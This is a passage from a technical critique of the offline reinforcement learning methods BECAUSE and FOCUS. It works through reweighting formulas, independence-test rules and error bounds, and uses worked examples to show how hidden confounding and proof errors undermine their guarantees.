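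Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome. If the bilinear form is correct, multiplying it by $\mu(s')^T K_\mu^{-1}$ and summing over all next states shows that the average of $\mu(s')^{T}K_\mu^{-1}$ equals $\phi(s,a)^{T}M$. The fit therefore matches the average outcome among logged cases with the same state and action. With a hidden confounder, that average is taken under the observational transition.

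When it updates the features, BECAUSE adds a small penalty on the size of the networks' weight matrices. When it updates M, the penalty is on the number of non-zero entries. In practice, it chooses these entries with a separate conditional independence test for each pair of features:

$$\phi^{(i)} \perp \mu^{(j)} \;\big|\; \phi^{(-i)}$$

BECAUSE tests whether current feature i and next-state feature j are independent given all the other current features. FOCUS conditions on the same features. For discrete data, BECAUSE uses the chi-squared test, which compares the counts in the log with those expected under independence. For continuous data, it uses a fast test designed for large samples.

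As in FOCUS, two features that nearly always match can each look redundant given the other, so the tests may drop both. This could be more common with learned features because the feature loss doesn't prevent two of them from carrying the same information.

### A reversed rule for removing links

A small p-value is evidence against independence, so FOCUS keeps a link when its p-value is at or below the threshold. The appendix by Lin and colleagues describes the opposite rule, which removes a link if its p-value is below the threshold.

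Suppose the test gives $10^{-12}$ for the brake and 0.6 for the wipers, and the threshold is $10^{-6}$. The usual rule keeps the brake and removes the wipers, while the rule in the appendix does the opposite.

The chosen thresholds make much more sense with the usual rule. They are $10^{-8}$ for Lift, $10^{-4}$ for Unlock (a grid world where an agent must find a key and open a door) and $10^{-6}$ for Crash (a driving task). Lin and colleagues describe Lift as having 15 state factors and four action factors. With one feature for each, M would have 19 × 15 = 285 entries, each needing a test. If most of the true entries were zero, a conventional threshold of 0.05 could produce about 14 false links by chance. A threshold of $10^{-8}$ would produce almost none, although it might miss weak causes.

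Under the rule in the appendix, the same threshold would remove an irrelevant link only about once in 100 million tests, so nearly all irrelevant links would stay. The rule would also remove the causes with the strongest evidence. It would then be hard to explain why BECAUSE outperformed a version of itself that kept every link. The most likely explanation is an error in the description, and the released code would show which rule the experiments used.

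### Planning with an energy score

BECAUSE then trains an energy-based model, a network that learns to give low scores to familiar transitions and high scores to unfamiliar ones. The familiar training examples are next-state features that follow a particular state and action. BECAUSE makes the unfamiliar examples by shuffling the features of different records, instead of searching for them with the usual random sampling procedure.

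For example, one record may show a car slowing down with a wet windscreen, and another a car keeping its speed with a dry one. Shuffling them produces a record of a car slowing down with a dry windscreen. Lin and colleagues report that training converged faster with these shuffled examples than with random ones. But shuffling can produce next states that are possible, as it does here, so a high score may sometimes mean only that a combination is rare.

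The planner subtracts the score $E_\theta$ from the reward:

$$\bar{Q}(s,a)=r(s,a)-E_\theta(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat{T}(s'|s,a)\,\hat{V}(s')$$

This has the same form as MOPO's penalized reward, with the energy score in place of the ensemble's uncertainty. The planner simulates many action sequences, takes the first action of the best one, and plans again from the state it reaches. In Lift, it plans 15 steps ahead with a population of 1,500 candidate sequences.

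The score lies between −1 and 1, so a very familiar transition receives a bonus instead of a penalty. The sign does not matter when the planner compares plans of equal length, since only differences between scores affect the ranking. But these differences can be as large as 2 per step, while reaching the goal earns a reward of only 1, and the formula has no adjustable weight like MOPO's λ to balance the score against the reward.

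In the windy corridor, the score offers little protection against confounding. Predicted success based on the log is 90% on the short route and 70% on the long one, so the short route's score would have to be at least 0.2 higher than the long route's to change the planner's choice. But each route makes up half the log, and the short one usually succeeds, so the score should not mark success on the short route as unfamiliar.

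### What the reweighting formula computes

The planner can choose correctly only if the transition model is right about the effects of actions, which is what the reweighting step is supposed to ensure. Lin and colleagues introduce it as a way to compute the "true unconfounded transition" (Equation 7 in their paper). Written as a weighted average, it is:

$$T(s'|s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{T}\,\bar{M}\,\mu(s'), \qquad \bar{M}=\sum_u W_a(u)\,M(u_c)$$

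$$W_a(u)=\frac{P(u)\,\pi_\beta(a|s,u_\pi)}{\sum_{v}P(v)\,\pi_\beta(a|s,v_\pi)}$$

Here u stands for $u_c$ and $u_\pi$ together, and v runs over the same values. The formula averages the matrices over the confounder's values, giving more weight to values under which the behaviour policy was likely to take action a.

BECAUSE cites Wang and colleagues for the weights in its derivation, but in their paper these weights appear in the formula for the observational transition P(s'|s,a). Their formula for the interventional transition P(s'|s,do(a)) is a plain average over the confounder, without the behaviour policy. They compare the two formulas to explain why confounded data are misleading.

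The windy corridor shows the difference. The wind is both $u_c$ and $u_\pi$, since it affects the short route's success and the demonstrator's choice:

| Wind | Share of trips | Chance that the demonstrator takes the short route | Weight in the formula | Success on the short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Bad | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

With these weights, the estimated success rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 90%, the same as in the log, instead of the correct 50%. BECAUSE would therefore choose the short route.

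The weights make short trips in good wind count for even more, though the log already overrepresents them because the demonstrator preferred them. To correct for this, we would divide by the demonstrator's probability of taking the route, not multiply by it. The 90 successful short trips in good wind would each count 1/0.9 times and the 10 failures in bad wind would each count 1/0.1 times, so each group would total 100. This gives the correct 50%, but it requires a record of the wind on each trip.

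Lin and colleagues also call the step a "soft intervention". A soft or stochastic intervention chooses the action at random instead of fixing it. In the definition that Wang and colleagues use, the random choice doesn't depend on the confounder. If a coin toss determined the route, the short route would succeed on 50% of the trips that took it, so this interpretation doesn't support the weights either.

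The formula also produces a different matrix for each action. The matrix for the long route uses the opposite weights, because the demonstrator mostly took that route in bad wind. Its entry for success on the short route is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 10%, which is how often the short route would have worked on the trips where the demonstrator took the long one.

Averaging the two matrices, weighted by how often the demonstrator took each route, gives 50%, as in the equation from Huang and colleagues. In general, averaging over all actions this way removes the behaviour policy from the formula and leaves the plain average of M, which is correct. But the log does not contain the 10% figure. The algorithm keeps one matrix for all actions, and its description does not explain how it combines the different versions.

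### When the weights cancel out

The difference between the weighted matrix and the plain average, written $\mathbb{E}_u$, is a covariance, as it was for the transition probabilities:

$$\bar{M}-\mathbb{E}_u[M(u_c)]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_u\big(M(u_c),\,\pi_\beta(a|s,u_\pi)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_u\left[\pi_\beta(a|s,u_\pi)\right]}$$

This is zero if $u_\pi$ and $u_c$ are independent, because the average of their product is then the product of their averages:

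$$\bar{M}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_u[M(u_c)]\;\mathbb{E}_u[\pi_\beta(a|s,u_\pi)]}{\mathbb{E}_u[\pi_\beta(a|s,u_\pi)]}=\mathbb{E}_u[M(u_c)]$$

Suppose the demonstrator ignores the wind but is in a bold mood on half the days and a cautious mood on the others, regardless of the weather. It takes the short route 90% of the time when bold and 10% of the time when cautious. Each combination of mood and wind occurs on a quarter of the trips, so the formula gives:

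$$\frac{0.25(1\times0.9)+0.25(1\times0.1)+0.25(0\times0.9)+0.25(0\times0.1)}{0.5}=0.5$$

The result is correct, but the ordinary success rate in the log would also be 50%, so the formula had no confounding to remove.

The weights also cancel if M does not vary with the confounder, as the strict version of the paper's invariance assumption requires. M(u_c) can then be taken outside the average, which leaves $\bar{M}=M$. The formula therefore changes nothing in either of these cases. When the covariance is not zero, it adds the confounding bias to the plain average.

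One could weaken the assumption to require only that the zeros of M stay the same. The corridor would still violate it, because the short route always succeeds in good wind and always fails in bad wind, so the zeros are in different places. If the short route instead succeeded 99% of the time in good wind and 1% of the time in bad wind, both matrices would have zeros in the same places. The weighted formula would then give a success rate of 89%, while the correct rate would still be 50%.

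In a smaller departure from the original formulas, Lin and colleagues average over one distribution of the confounder for all states, while Wang and colleagues use its distribution in the current state. The two are equivalent only if the state carries no information about the confounder. In the driving example, slow cars were more often on wet roads, so the average for slow cars should give wet roads more weight.

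### What averaging over batches can still do

Even if the formula were correct, an offline learner could not compute it as written. It requires a matrix for each value of the hidden variable, the distribution of that variable, and how the behaviour policy depends on it. The logged data do not include this variable, and the published algorithm does not infer it or estimate the behaviour policy.

Lin and colleagues describe M(u_c) as an estimate from each batch of trajectories, so in practice the step is probably an average of the matrices estimated from different batches. Averaging can make the model less dependent on the errors of any one test, a benefit unrelated to hidden confounding. For example, if the tests find a false link in one of 20 batches and a real link in 18, the average gives the false link a weight of 0.05 and the real one 0.9.

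Averaging could also reduce confounding if the batches happened to separate different values of the hidden variable. Suppose one batch contains the 100 trips in good wind and another the 100 trips in bad wind. The short route succeeds on 100% of its trips in the first batch and 0% in the second, so the unweighted average is the correct 50%. But the formula would weight each batch by its number of trips on the short route, which brings the result back to 90%.

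In this favourable case, the batch label identifies the wind, so the wind is in effect recorded. If each batch is instead a random sample of all the trips, the success rate is about 90% in every batch, and any average of these rates is also about 90%.

Whether M is binary or holds strengths also matters. The equations treat its entries as strengths, but the paper's list of notation calls M binary, and an independence test gives only a yes or a no. The choice of route affects the chance of success, so its link should be present in every batch. Averaging then leaves that link at full strength, and the features, which BECAUSE fits to the log, determine how large the effect is.

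Fitting the features again could even undo a correct matrix. Suppose someone gave BECAUSE the interventional matrix for the corridor:

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long route | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If the features for taking the short route are (1, 0), the model predicts 50%, which is the correct interventional answer. But predicting 90% gives a lower error on the log, and the next feature update can reach 90% by changing the features to (−1, 2), since −1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.7 = 0.9. The penalty on the networks' weights may make the change slightly smaller, but nothing in the feature loss favours the interventional answer.

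### Why correcting the formula would not be enough

Replacing the weighted average with a plain one would fix the formula, but computing it would still require knowing how transitions depend on the hidden variable. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, who also study a hidden context, need proxies and invertible matrices just to identify the rewards. BECAUSE has no proxy, instrument or experimental data.

Yu's proof about logs applies here too, because BECAUSE would learn the same model from the identical logs of its two environments.

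The strict invariance assumption would rule out the environment where the outcome depends on a hidden variable, because its transition matrix varies with that variable. BECAUSE would then be right about the other environment, but only because the assumption excludes hidden confounding.

Versions of the abstract also differ on the primary source of objective mismatch. In the conference version, Lin and colleagues name "underlying confounders" in the offline data. In the version on the first author's website, they name distribution shift instead and do not mention confounders. The second description is closer to what the method can correct.

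It is also closer to what the experiments vary. To vary $u_\pi$, Lin and colleagues collected data with random, medium and expert behaviour policies. They describe these policies in terms of random actions, targeted search and planning, and do not mention the policies having any information that the learner lacked. To vary $u_c$, they changed the link between the cube's colour and position in Lift, the number of doors to open or the number of pedestrians. The learner's recorded state in Lift includes both colour and position, so that task tests a spurious correlation between recorded variables.

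## What do the error bounds guarantee?

BECAUSE and FOCUS each prove a bound on their method's error. Both bounds assume that the log has no hidden confounder. The proof in BECAUSE also contains an invalid step, and once that step is corrected, a sparse causal structure barely reduces the amount of data required. The bound in FOCUS grows with the number of spurious inputs, but it assumes the correct causal structure is already known.

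### The pessimism lemma

The theorem for BECAUSE builds on a general result that Jin and colleagues proved for planners that subtract a penalty. Such a planner works backwards from the last step. At each step h, it estimates the value of an action as the reward plus the average estimated value of the next state, then subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$. The penalty is called an uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at least as large as the error in that estimate for every state, action and step. The planner's policy then satisfies:

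$$V_1^*(s_1) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1)+\Gamma_2(s_2,a_2)+\dots+\Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\big]$$

The left side is the suboptimality gap, and the right side is twice the total penalty along the path of the best policy π*. To prove this, let $\iota_h$ be the amount by which the planner's penalized estimate falls short of the one it would compute with the true transitions. The gap then splits exactly into three parts:

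$$-\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] \;+\; \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h] \;+\; \text{optimization error}$$

The optimization error is zero or negative if the planner always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Because the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error, $\iota_h$ lies between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$. The sum of $\iota_h$ over the learned policy's path therefore cannot increase the gap, and the sum over the best policy's path is at most the right side of the lemma.

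The lemma does not require good coverage of bad actions. In the earlier example, the log of 500 decisions contained 495 of action A and five of action B. With δ at 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives penalties of 0.07 for A and 0.66 for B. Subtracting these penalties lowers Model 1's estimates to 0.54 for A and 0.14 for B, so the planner chooses A, and the lemma guarantees a gap of at most 0.13. If B had been the better action, the bound would have been 1.32, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1.

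*False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a version of the bound for discounted rewards, in which the penalty t steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With γ = 0.99 and the same penalty u at every step, the gap is at most 200u.

Jin and colleagues also worked out the penalty for linear Markov decision processes, where the transition probabilities and average rewards are linear in d known features φ(s,a). The penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{\phi^T\Sigma^{-1}\phi}$, where Σ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^T$ over the log. It is smaller when the log covers the features better, so it can be small even for a combination that the log lacks. Suppose a driving log has 100 examples each of "brake and wipers on", "only wipers on" and "both off", but none of "only brake on". Suppose also that the features of the missing combination equal those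 of "both on" plus those of "both off", minus those of "only wipers on". Then its penalty is only about √3 times that of a logged combination.

If K logged trajectories cover the best policy's path well, the gap shrinks as $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on their general bound for linear problems by more than factors of d and H.

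The lemma holds however the data collector chooses actions, even if the aim is to mislead the learner, as long as there is no hidden confounding. In the illustrative windy corridor, the logged success rate is 90% on the short route and 70% on the long one, so the planner takes the short route. With 100 trips on each route, both penalties are 0.15, and the lemma would bound the gap at 0.30. With 10,000 trips on each, the bound would be 0.03. The true gap is 0.20 in both cases, so the bound is correct but loose with the smaller log and false with the larger one.

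### BECAUSE's Theorem 1

Lin and colleagues use the pessimism lemma with a penalty based on the core matrix M. With probability at least 1 − δ, their theorem states:

$$V_1^*(\tilde s)-V_1^{\pi}(\tilde s)\;\lesssim\;\min\{F,\,N\}\;\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s_h,a_h)}}\right]$$

The two expressions in the minimum are:

$$F=C_1\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}\;\log\frac{\|M\|_0}{\xi},\qquad N=C_s\,\sigma\sqrt{\|M\|_0}$$

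| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $V_1^*(\tilde s)-V_1^{\pi}(\tilde s)$ | Suboptimality gap when the episode starts in state $\tilde s$ |
| ≲ | At most, apart from a constant factor |
| $\lVert M\rVert_0$ | Number of non-zero entries in the true core matrix, or causal links |
| $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert$ | Number of possible states |
| σ | Standard deviation of the noise in the transition model |
| ξ | Chosen accuracy, between 0 and 1 |
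| δ | Probability that the bound fails |
| n(s,a) | Number of times the log contains action a in state s |
| H, π* | Number of steps in an episode, and the best policy |
| $C_1$, $C_s$ | Constants that depend on the features and not on the amount of data |

Quadrupling the number of examples of every state and action halves the bound. The second expression in the minimum is the reason to use causal structure, because it depends on the number of links rather than the number of states. When it is the smaller of the two, reducing the number of links in the matrix to a quarter also halves the bound.

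### From a regression to two errors

The proof treats the entries of M as the coefficients of a linear regression. The target is the fraction of logged cases with state s and action a in which the next state was s'. The inputs are the products of each current feature with each next-state feature. In the brake example from the previous section, four current features and two next-state features give eight products. If the driver brakes with the wipers on and the car slows down, two of the products are 1 and the rest are 0. The regression adds the matching entries of M, 0.9 and 0, and predicts a probability of 0.9. A penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients favours a sparse M.

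The pessimism lemma requires a limit on the error in an action's estimated value. This error is a sum over next states of the error in each probability times the value of that state, so it satisfies:

$$\Big|\sum_{s'}(\hat T-T)(s'|s,a)\,\hat V(s')\Big| \;\le\; \max_{s'}\big|(\hat T-T)(s'|s,a)\big| \times \sum_{s'}|\hat V(s')|$$

Lin and colleagues assume that the values of all states sum to at most 1, which leaves only the largest error in a probability. With suitably scaled features, that is no larger than the largest error in a coefficient. They then compare three sets of coefficients: the estimate $\hat\beta_D$ from the actual log, the estimate $\hat\beta_{D^*}$ from an infinite log with the same behaviour policy, and the true values β:

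$$\|\hat\beta_D-\beta\|_\infty \;\le\; \underbrace{\|\hat\beta_D-\hat\beta_{D^*}\|_\infty}_{\text{finite data}} + \underbrace{\|\hat\beta_{D^*}-\beta\|_\infty}_{\text{noise}}$$

The proof bounds the finite-data error by running the same fitting algorithm on both logs. Each iteration can increase the difference between the estimates by at most the difference between the observed frequencies, about $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/n(s,a)}$. The algorithm needs about $\log(\|M\|_0/\xi)$ iterations to get close to its final answer. Multiplying these two quantities gives the first expression in the minimum.

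The noise error comes from a standard result on sparse regression. With $\|M\|_0$ non-zero coefficients and noise of size σ, the error is about $\sigma\sqrt{\|M\|_0/n(s,a)}$, which gives the second expression.

The fitting algorithm in the proof uses soft thresholding, although Lin and colleagues call it hard thresholding. Both methods set small coefficients to zero, but soft thresholding also shrinks the remaining coefficients by the threshold. The proof requires soft thresholding because hard thresholding can magnify a tiny difference. With a threshold of 0.5, hard thresholding turns 0.499 and 0.501 into 0 and 0.501, while soft thresholding turns them into 0 and 0.001. But soft thresholding penalizes the size of the coefficients rather than their number, so it solves a different regression problem. In the experiments, Lin and colleagues used neither method and chose the entries of M with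 independence tests.

### How much data the theorem requires

Lin and colleagues rearrange the bound into the number of visits to each state-action pair that would bring the gap down to ξ:

$$n \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\min\left\{C_1^2\log^2\left(\|M\|_0/\xi\right)|\mathcal S|,\; C_s^2\sigma^2\|M\|_0\right\} H^2\log(1/\delta)}{\xi^2}$$

Suppose both constants are 1, the noise σ is 0.1, an episode has 10 steps, the target ξ is 0.1 and the failure probability δ is 0.05. With 20 non-zero entries in M and 100 states, the second expression in the minimum is by far the smaller, at 0.1² × 20 = 0.2. The requirement is then:

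$$\frac{0.2\times 10^2\times\log 20}{0.1^2}\approx 6{,}000$$

With 400 non-zero entries, the data requirement would be 20 times as large, or about 120,000. If the theorem were right, knowing that only 20 of the 400 possible links were real would reduce the requirement by 95%.

The published formula applies this requirement to the average number of visits along the best policy's path, but a high average does not ensure a small bound on the gap. Suppose half the pairs on the path have 12,000 visits each and the other half have one each. The average is about 6,000, but the bound is 3.9 instead of 0.1 because the rarely visited pairs account for most of the sum in the theorem. The requirement should therefore apply to every pair that the best policy is likely to reach.

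Few real logs would meet this requirement. Lin and colleagues used 200 episodes in the Unlock task, so an average episode would have to contain the same state-action pair 30 times. In Lift and Crash, they used 1,000 episodes with continuous states and actions, where an exact pair rarely occurs twice. These comparisons are rough because the true constants are unknown, but a theorem that depends on visits to exact pairs is a poor fit for continuous tasks. The linear bound of Jin and colleagues depends instead on how well the data cover the features. It applies to BECAUSE's model, with any M, if the features are known, the rewards are linear in them and the data are unconfounded.

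### A sum replaced by a minimum

The proof ends by adding the finite-data error to the noise error and then incorrectly replacing the sum with the smaller of the two. If one error can be as large as 0.50 and the other 0.01, the total can be 0.51, which exceeds the claimed bound of 0.01. The sum is at most twice the larger error, so the bound should depend on that error. Using the smaller error would be safe only if the two were always of similar size.

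In the example, they are not. With 100 states and 20 links, the finite-data expression is log(200) × √100 = 53, while the noise expression is 0.1 × √20 = 0.45. Keeping the sum changes the number of visits required for each pair:

| Non-zero entries in M | Published formula | With the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,000 | 86 million |
| 400 | 120,000 | 216 million |

Twenty times as many links now require only 2.5 times as much data, because the number of links enters the larger expression only through a logarithm.

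The same step also omits an error of ξ/2 left over from stopping the fitting algorithm early. The pessimism lemma doubles this error and adds it up over the episode. With 10 steps and ξ = 0.1, it contributes 1.0 to the bound on the gap, however much data the log contains. This omission is easier to repair, because running the algorithm longer would make the error negligible and add only to the logarithm.

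A better proof might recover the benefit of sparsity. The finite-data error is large because the current proof compares observed frequencies over all states before using sparsity. One could instead treat the sampling error as the regression noise and apply the sparse-regression result directly to the actual log. The noise would then be the standard deviation of an event that either happens or doesn't, which can be as high as 0.5, whereas noise set by the environment could be as low as 0.1. At 0.5, the requirement for 20 links would rise from 6,000 to about 150,000. Lin and colleagues do not give such a proof, which would need its own conditions on the features and the log.

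### Do the values of all states sum to one?

The assumption that state values sum to at most 1 comes from the reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Lin and colleagues argue that the planner is in effect predicting the probability that the next state is the goal, and that probabilities sum to 1.

The value of a state is the chance of reaching the goal from it. These chances need not sum to 1 across states, although the probabilities of the possible next states from a single state do. If an agent can always walk to the goal at the end of a ten-cell corridor, every cell has a value of 1 and the values sum to 10. The assumption that values sum to 1 holds at the last step, when only the goal has any value, but generally not before that.

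With 100 states that can all reach the goal, the sum can be as high as 100. The proof's error bound is then 100 times as large, and the number of visits needed grows by a factor of 10,000. Even the published formula would require about 60 million visits per pair instead of 6,000.

A bound based on another inequality requires much less data. This inequality multiplies the total error in the next-state probabilities by the largest value of any single state, which is at most 1 if the agent can earn the reward only once. The proof already cites a bound on that total error for a table of counts, which is about $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/n(s,a)}$. With the constants set to 1 as before, a planner that used this table, with no features or causal mask, would need about 3 million visits per pair. The corrected theorem requires 86 million and still relies on the assumption about the sum of the values. These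 are only upper bounds, so counting may not work better than BECAUSE in practice. But the theorem provides no evidence that the mask reduces the amount of data needed.

### Where confounding disappears from the proof

The observational transition is the fraction of cases in an infinite log in which s' follows s and a. The proof treats this fraction as the true transition probability plus independent noise that averages zero. In the corridor, the 40-point difference between the short route's logged and true success rates has the same sign and size in every large log, so it is not noise.

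No term in the theorem represents this difference. The corridor has two routes and two outcomes, so its interventional matrix has four non-zero entries. With the same constants and noise level as before, 100 trips on each route would give a bound of 0.035, but the true gap is 0.20. Larger constants would raise the bound, but it would still shrink towards zero as the log grew, while the gap stayed at 0.20.

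The theorem does not cover the corridor, because it assumes that the transition model is a structural causal model with jointly independent noise terms, which is the usual way to assume that there are no hidden common causes. The proof also uses a direct estimate of M, not the reweighted matrix $\bar M$, so the guarantee does not depend on the step that Lin and colleagues introduced to remove confounding.

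The guarantee is also for a different planner from the one BECAUSE uses. The pessimism lemma requires a penalty at least as large as the error, so the penalty can't be negative. BECAUSE's energy score can be negative, and nobody has shown that it is at least as large as the error. Computing the penalty from the proof would require knowing the noise level, the number of true links and the constants.

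Finally, the theorem compares policies in the environment that produced the log. It applies to a changed environment only under the strict invariance assumption that the transition probabilities stay the same.

### FOCUS's bound on spurious inputs

Zhu and colleagues start with one next-state variable Y, one real cause $X_c$ and one spurious input $X_s$. In the training data, $X_s$ is approximately g times $X_c$. If the true weight of the cause is β, a linear model can move some of it to the spurious input:

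$$\hat Y = (\beta-\lambda g)\,X_c+\lambda X_s$$

In the driving log with 1,000 moments, β was −10 km/h for the brake, g was 0.99, and a penalty on large weights gave the wipers a weight λ of about −2.5. When the correlation breaks, the average size of the prediction error is at most:

$$X_{\max}\,|\lambda|\,(|g|+1)+\varepsilon_c$$

Here $X_{\max}$ is the largest size of an input and $\varepsilon_c$ is the largest error of the best causal model. For the wipers, the spurious part is about 4.9 km/h. The actual error is about 2.5 km/h if the driver uses only the brake or only the wipers, which is well within the bound.

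Zhu and colleagues also derive a formula for λ and conclude that it always lies between −1/2 and 1/2:

$$\lambda=\frac{\beta g}{\beta^2+g^2+1+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_c^2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\beta^2}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the cause, and $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the part of the spurious input that the cause does not predict. A stronger correlation between the two inputs makes $\sigma_s^2$ smaller and λ larger. But the formula holds only for one strength of penalty, and the wipers' weight of −2.5 falls outside its limits. Its result also depends on the units. It assigns about 1% of the brake's effect to the wipers when speed is in km/h, and 33% when the same data are expressed in tens of km/h. The limit of 1/2 is therefore not a general property of spurious inputs.

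The full theorem limits the difference between a policy's value in the learned model, $V_\pi^{\hat M}$, and its true value:

$$\left|V_\pi^{\hat M}-V_\pi\right| \le \frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}S_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[n_s\varepsilon_c+(1+g_{\max})\,\lambda_{\max}\,n_s(n_s+n_a)R_{spu}\Big]$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $S_{\max}$ is the largest value of any state variable, such as a speed. The state has $n_s$ variables and the action has $n_a$. Any of these can be an input when the model predicts each state variable, so there are $n_s(n_s+n_a)$ possible input-output pairs. $R_{spu}$ is the share of these pairs that are spurious, and $g_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the largest magnitudes of g and λ. The policy shift $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the behaviour policy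 in any state.

A correct mask sets $R_{spu}$ to zero, which removes the last term of the bound however strong the correlations in the logged data are. But the mask does not change the policy-shift term, so the bound does not guarantee a small error when the new policy departs from the logged behaviour.

The bounds are too large to be useful as guarantees. Zhu and colleagues' driving task has six state variables and one action variable, which make 42 possible inputs. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, $S_{\max}$ and $g_{\max}$ are 1, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is 1/2. A policy's value is then at most 10, but each spurious input adds 45 to the bound, and a policy shift of only 0.01 adds 28.

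### Why a smaller bound is weak evidence for the mask

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the theorem that causal models can outperform ordinary ones, and the journal version, *Offline model-based reinforcement learning with causal structured world models*, repeats the claim. However, a smaller upper bound on the error does not prove that the error itself is smaller, and the way the proof splits the error makes the comparison less informative.

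The proof first replaces the new policy with the behaviour policy, and the policy-shift term accounts for the difference. What remains is the model's error under the behaviour policy, where spurious inputs do little harm because the correlations still hold. In the wiper example, that error averaged 0.05 km/h. The proof then replaces this error with the much larger limit for data in which the correlation no longer holds. This is valid, but it means the term for spurious inputs does not measure the damage they do under the new policy.

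The simulation lemma supports using a mask more directly, because the error in it can be averaged over the states and actions the new policy visits, where the wipers and the brake may no longer be correlated.

Zhu and colleagues give an example of a problem that prediction error doesn't measure. A rooster's crowing predicts the sunrise perfectly, but a planner that mistakes the crowing for the cause will make the rooster crow to bring on a sunny day.

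The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. Zhu and colleagues prove it for linear models and, as they acknowledge, it takes the true causal structure as given, so it doesn't include errors from FOCUS's independence tests. A mask that deleted every input would also have no spurious ones, but its model would be useless. The bound has no term for the number of logged examples. The theorem is about one policy's value, not the suboptimality gap, so a guarantee for the learned policy would also need the bound for the best policy, which may be much further from the behaviour policy. The noise in Y must also be independent of Y's real causes. If the action is one of those causes, a hidden confounder breaks this condition, as it breaks the conditions in Jin and colleagues' lemma and BECAUSE's theorem.

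### What a bound for confounded data would need

A valid bound for confounded data needs a term that does not shrink as the log grows. Pace and colleagues likewise class confounding as a structural bias, separate from estimation error. No method can remove this term, because the two possible clinics described earlier produce the same log. Treatment A cures 40% of patients and B 30% in the first clinic, while A cures nobody and B 37.5% in the second. A learner must follow the same policy in both. If it gives A to a share p of patients, its gap is 0.10 × (1 − p) in the first clinic and 0.375 × p in the second. The best compromise is to give A to 21% of patients, which leaves a gap of about 8 percentage points in both. No learner can guarantee a smaller gap from this log, even with unlimited data.

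The pessimism lemma can include such a term, because it requires only that the penalty cover the whole error. Suppose $b_h(s,a)$ is a limit on the part of the error that comes from using the observational transition in place of the interventional one. If planning on the recorded state is still a Markov decision process, a planner that subtracts both penalties satisfies:

$$V_1^*-V_1^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;2\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]+2\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[b_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

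Here V* is the value of the best policy that uses only the recorded state. More data reduce Γ but not b. DOVI's regret bound has no b term because its logged data include the confounder or an intermediate step that lets the algorithm correct for it.

*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* gives an exact formula for the bias in the transition probabilities, with u as the hidden variable and $\pi_b$ as the behaviour policy:

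$$P(s'|s,do(a))-P(s'|s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_b(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s,u)}-1\right)\mathbf 1\{s'\}\;\Big|\;s,a\right]$$

The term $\mathbf 1\{s'\}$ is 1 if the next state is s' and 0 otherwise. For success on the short route, the formula gives (0.5/0.9 − 1) × 0.9 = −0.4, the correct difference between 50% and 90%. A learner can't compute the formula because the log does not contain u.

In the paper, the analyst therefore chooses a number Λ that limits how much the hidden variable can change the odds of an action. One way to choose Λ is to compare the hidden variable with recorded ones. In lung cancer prevention, for example, an unrecorded variable is very unlikely to matter more than whether the patient smokes. The paper contrasts this limit with ordinary pessimism, whose penalties come from statistical uncertainty.

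Given Λ, the interventional probability of each next state is at least α times the observational one, where $\alpha=\pi_b(a|s)+(1-\pi_b(a|s))/\Lambda$. It follows that the bias term can be:

$$b_h(s,a)=V_{\max}\,\big(1-\pi_b(a|s)\big)\left(1-\frac1\Lambda\right)$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible remaining reward. With Λ = 1 there is no confounding and the term is zero. As Λ grows, the term approaches the full width of the Manski bounds.

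This term quickly makes the guarantee useless over several steps. The earlier target was a gap of 0.1 over 10 steps, with a total reward of at most 1. If the behaviour policy took each of the best policy's actions half the time, the bound would meet that target only for Λ below about 1.01, even with unlimited data. The hidden variable could then hardly influence the logged actions.

The paper gets tighter results by computing the worst case directly. The lowest possible value of an action is α times its average logged outcome plus 1 − α times the average of the worst 1/(1+Λ) of those outcomes. In the corridor, the demonstrator's odds of taking the short route are 9 to 1 in good wind and 1 to 1 overall, so Λ is 9 and α is 0.56. The worst 10% of outcomes on either route are all failures, so the minimum success rates are 0.56 × 90% = 50% for the short route and 0.56 × 70% = 39% for the long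 one. The planner still takes the short route. The same method puts the long route's success rate at no more than 83%, so the learner can guarantee that the gap is at most 33 points. The true gap is 20 points, and a larger log would not improve the guarantee.

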